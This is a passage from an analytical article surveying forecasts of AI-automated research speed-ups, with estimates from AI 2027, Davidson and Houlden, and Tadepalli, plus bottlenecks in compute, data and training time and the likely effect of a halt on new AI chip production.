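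With abundant labour, researchers could also analyse each idea more thoroughly before testing it, stop unpromising runs sooner and find more of the bugs that waste compute. *AI 2027* estimated such gains one by one, allowing for limited compute, and forecast a fivefold speed-up from AI that matches the best human programmers and a 417-fold speed-up from AI that also matches the best researchers. Davidson and Houlden report both figures, which imply that most of the estimated speed-up depends on research judgement rather than programming.

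More efficient code reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, but a company can't run more full-scale experiments if it always uses the saved compute to train a more capable model.

The solver and chess records do little to settle this dispute because ordinary computers can test those programs at full scale. In AI, using Whitfill and Wu's ratio, a company's research compute for a year would be one-third of its training compute, which is too little for one experiment as large as that year's training.

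These records also don't show where the limit of AI software lies. Stockfish's efficiency was still doubling about once a year after decades of work on chess engines, which is good evidence that a mature program can still have a lot of room to improve. But a chess engine improves at one fixed task, and its rate of improvement depends on ideas that have no counterpart in training a language model, so we can't use chess to estimate either the speed of AI software progress or its limit.

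### Tasks, data and training time

Besides experiments, Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, the compute for running AI researchers, training compute and high-quality data as possible bottlenecks.

In the newest model, Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks, some of which only people can do, and assumes that progress on one task can't fully replace progress on another. If AI can do half of the tasks, even an unlimited supply of automated researchers raises research output at most sixfold. If it can do 90 percent, the limit is about 370-fold, under the central assumption about how well tasks replace each other. Research therefore keeps accelerating only if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

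It also requires that running AI take less compute over time. Otherwise a fixed number of automated researchers has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli measures the spread of automation by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still required people, though he attributes less than half of the trend to software.

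Both conditions held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, and the efficiency of running AI was the tighter constraint in 80 percent. The central estimate has efficiency rising 2.5-fold a year. At 1.6-fold, the rate Gundlach found in the NanoGPT speedrun, the returns would be about 0.55, far below the threshold. The comparison is loose because the speedrun measures the efficiency of training models, not of running them. Tadepalli warns against reading 49 percent as a probability. The model leaves out compute for experiments, and a shortage of experiments would make sustained acceleration less likely than the simulations suggest. It also leaves out the possibility that AI will become better than any person at choosing research directions, which would make sustained acceleration more likely.

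Data may be easier to replace in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace after 2028. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers reduces the need for such text in mathematics and programming. AI research shares some of this advantage, but fields such as biology may have to wait for laboratory results.

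Some training runs last three months or more. Davidson and Houlden tested the effect of this delay by making their simulated company spend part of each software gain on shortening its training runs, and the odds hardly changed. However, their model sets no minimum length for a run, and some training steps must happen in sequence, no matter how many chips or researchers are available.

### What a halt on new chips would do

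On the feedback view, if governments stopped the production of new AI chips shortly before AI could do all AI research, they would remove one source of progress but leave a faster one, software improvement. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the existing chips could still deliver 6 to 16 years' worth of progress, and the median initial speed-up alone would bring four years' worth in the first year. Forethought's podcast describes a software intelligence explosion as harder to govern than one that needs new chips and factories.

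Those who expect a compute bottleneck can infer that the halt would have a much larger effect. With equal weights and ρ = −1, unlimited research labour would at most double the pace of software progress. If hardware and software had each supplied half of AI progress, this doubling would only make up for the lost hardware progress. Overall progress would continue at its old pace for a while and then slow as ideas became harder to find. At ρ = −0.2, the halt would still limit the speed-up, but the limit would be 32-fold, so a great deal of progress could happen before it was reached.

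Epoch AI finds arguments for and against a software-driven intelligence explosion, and neither side clearly outweighs the other. Earlier forecasts may have underestimated how fast software improves, which would make an explosion more likely than they implied. But they also ignored improvements that depend on larger training runs, which makes it less likely.

Some of the 2026 proposals would limit research as well as chips. Tadepalli suggests that a government trying to slow AI should target efficiency, because keeping the returns to efficiency research at or below 1 rules out sustained acceleration in the model, however fast capability improves. At the central estimate, this would mean lowering the returns by about 6 percent, but nobody can yet measure them that precisely. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments prepare ways to verify agreements on the pace of AI progress and to pause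 particular research in data centres. They also want companies to report how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu had to guess these figures.
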